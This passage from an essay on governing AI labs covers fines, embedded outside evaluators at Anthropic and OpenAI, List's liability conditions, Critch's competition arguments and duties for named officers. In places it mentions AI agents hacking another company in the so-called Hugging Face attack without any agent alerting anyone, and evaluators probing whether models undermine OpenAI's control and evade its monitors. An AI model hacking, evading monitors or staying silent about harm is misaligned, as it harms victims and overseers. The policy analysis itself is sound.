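California comes close to what realists would want, because it requires a company's framework to cover internal governance and the dangers of models the company uses only internally. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies to assign responsibility for risk at each level of the organisation.

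A penalty can change a company's conduct only if it is large enough to affect the company's plans. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million under the EU's law, but a $1 million penalty in California might cost it less than delaying a product by a week. List mentions penalties that target a company's operating permissions as well as its assets. A lab would find it hard to write off a three-month suspension of its permission to train models as an ordinary expense.

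### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would test the company's models and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued for this broader role in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), on the grounds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

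By mid-October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

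Earlier terms gave companies more control. Any company could withdraw partway through the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An agreement let Anthropic veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though the company made no redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the organisations' reports and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail.

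| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them, and whether monitoring would reveal it | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
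| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors may have missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce: six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

These assessors mostly study models and the tests OpenAI runs on them. METR's work at Anthropic has been closer to a study of the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March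 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR could also compare what Anthropic concluded privately with what it told the public. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public report in August said its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that the true figure could plausibly be higher than 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

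Comparisons like these help evaluators judge whether a lab is an agent, because an official finding counts as the lab's belief only if it guides what the lab does. An evaluator who has read both versions can check which one managers relied on. To see how the decision was made, the evaluator would also need to learn who chose the public wording, who objected, and whether a different finding would have changed the lab's plans.

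Outsiders have much less evidence to work with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. When a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

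Access at OpenAI is narrower. Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

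The rule about interviews matters to the dispute over group agency because it favours the company's authorised statements over what its members say. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that several colleagues doubted an official safety finding, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. An eliminativist who wants to know what individuals privately believed would find this restriction especially damaging. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

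Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee can therefore act on outside evidence even if the public never sees it.

Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but the law gives bank examiners their powers, and a bank can't dismiss them. A law could give AI evaluators the same protection.

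It would not solve the problem raised in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), which is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be open, so that others can help develop standards. Anthropic's redactions make it difficult for others to do this.

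### List's two conditions for autonomous systems

List proposes that regulators permit an AI system to act on its own in high-stakes settings only if its makers have engineered it to function as a moral agent, or if somebody has arranged to take on liability for what it does. Ideally both conditions would hold, with the transfer of liability as a backup. The rule would cover driverless cars, military drones and some medical and financial systems, but not a robotic floor cleaner or an automated train in a tunnel, whose effects don't spread far.

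Under the first condition, an AI agent taking a hacking test would have to recognise that breaking into another company is wrong, and refrain for that reason. It isn't clear how a regulator could certify this, because a model might give excellent moral reasons in an interview and ignore them when a task proved impossible. The agent that vetoed a manipulative email during the Hugging Face attack would have passed a test about emails, but that wouldn't have shown whether it would refrain from hacking.

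The second condition is easier to check. Before a lab lets its models test their own security, it could sign an agreement to pay anyone the models harm, so that victims wouldn't have to prove which engineer was careless. The agreement would give the lab a reason to want its models to have a moral sense, though it wouldn't give them one.

List regards companies as artificial intelligence made up of people, so one could extend the first condition to labs. A regulator might let a lab train very capable models only if somebody inside it can raise moral objections and change the outcome. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee would count towards meeting this requirement only if they had real influence over such decisions.

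### Changing what competition rewards

Critch offers a remedy for each explanation of how the production web, a network of automated companies, could destroy humanity. The agent-focused remedy is to ensure that all the agents strongly prefer to keep humans alive and in control. The agent-agnostic remedy is to reduce competitive pressure and give companies more cooperative ways to deal with one another.

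In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch calls both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. But aligning or shutting down one company may not stop the process, and may be harder than changing the structure in which all the companies operate. The agent-agnostic remedy is less developed, though, and Critch concedes that more work is needed to determine how much competitive pressure is tolerable and what would convince companies and others that a new arrangement is more cooperative.

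A rule that applies to every lab is the simplest way to reduce the pressure. In the two-lab example, a large enough fine made both labs careful without changing what either wanted. Amodei has since proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. A lab would not fall behind its rivals by obeying such a limit, because they would have to obey it too.

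Another option is to make labs pay for the risks they create. Suppose a lab could save $50 million by skipping a safety test, but this would add a 1% chance of an accident causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a lab that had to pay for all of it would run the test. If the lab could pay only $4 billion before going bankrupt, its expected cost would be $40 million, and skipping the test would save it money.

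The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Labs would then pay for part of the larger risk while they still had money. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect through its premiums. Both require someone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, which Cotra's argument suggests nobody can yet do well.

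Labs can't simply agree to slow down, because US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement to delay new models could fail for the same reason, but labs could share testing methods without limiting what anyone sells.

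Labs may, however, jointly ask the government for a law that restricts them all. The Supreme Court held in a 1961 case about railways and truckers that antitrust law doesn't forbid joint lobbying. Antitrust law has a different problem in Critch's stories, where the production web sells goods so cheaply that regulators who judge companies by their effect on consumers can't make a case against it.

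Like a lab, a country that slows down alone may lose business to others, so it is tempted to relax its rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with a similar temptation by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join. An AI agreement could restrict chip sales in the same way, but its members would also have to verify what labs do with the chips they have. If Anthropic won't show its evidence to a British parliamentary committee, it is unlikely to show it to inspectors from a rival power. Counting chips and data centres would reveal fewer secrets, but also less about how fast research is going.

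### Duties for named people

Someone who thinks only individuals act will want rules that apply directly to individuals. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not qualify.

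Whistleblowing also requires a human witness. As models do more of a lab's work, fewer people may see what goes wrong. METR's search found no agent that had alerted anyone to the Hugging Face attack. Labs could record what their agents do and assign particular employees to review the records, but an employee can review only a small part of what thousands of agents write.

US law sometimes punishes executives for harm they didn't personally cause. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rodents that inspectors found in one of its warehouses. Park had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to use it. British banks must assign specific responsibilities to senior managers, and regulators can penalise a manager if a breach occurs in their area and they didn't take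 reasonable steps to prevent it.

An AI law could require one officer to certify a model's test results and another to certify its safeguards. This would discourage strategic voting on the release committee. If B had to certify the test results and could be fired or fined for lying, B would have less reason to vote falsely that the model failed.

A referee quoted by List suggests going further and barring people guilty of bad conduct from practising again, because it is often hard to punish a company except by taking its money. But severe personal penalties might lead officers to refuse to approve anything risky, avoid putting their doubts in writing, or leave the job to someone less careful.

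When an officer leaves, a duty attached to the post passes to the successor. Ludwig could explain this by the rules and expectations that define the officer's role, while List could treat the post as part of the company's organisation. The duty would pass in the same way on either account.

### The cost of choosing the wrong view

Suppose a government treats the AI industry as an agent and tries to bargain with it. The government invites the heads of the five largest labs, who promise to slow down. They can't commit a sixth lab, a chip maker or a foreign investor, and those who keep the promise lose customers to companies that never made it. The government also loses time it could have spent passing a law. If the deal fails, it may conclude that someone broke their word, when nobody could have kept the promise for the whole industry.

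The opposite mistake is to treat a lab as part of a process that responds only to prices. A regulator who made this mistake would set a fee for risky training and wait for the lab to train less. But a lab can also try to change the fee, move its work abroad or influence who measures the risk. For example, EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The proposal may be good, but it would come from a company helping to design its own inspection, and a regulator who assumed that labs only respond to incentives might mistake it for neutral advice.

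A regulator can also be wrong to treat a lab's decisions as simply those of its executives. Removing a chief executive achieves little if the lab's targets and procedures lead the next one to make the same decisions. But if one executive did control everything, a fine on the company would make shareholders pay for that person's choices and leave the executive in charge.

Mistakenly treating a lab as an agent seems less harmful than mistakenly treating the industry as one. Even if a lab has no goals of its own, its managers can carry out duties placed on it, and its lawyers can sign an agreement that a court will enforce. The industry has no such managers or lawyers. A regulator unsure whether either is an agent would therefore do better to address each lab as one, watch what it lobbies for, and use common rules to change how the labs compete. That advice would change if the labs formed a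 body with the power to bind them, since the government could then bargain with that body and would have another organised lobby to watch.
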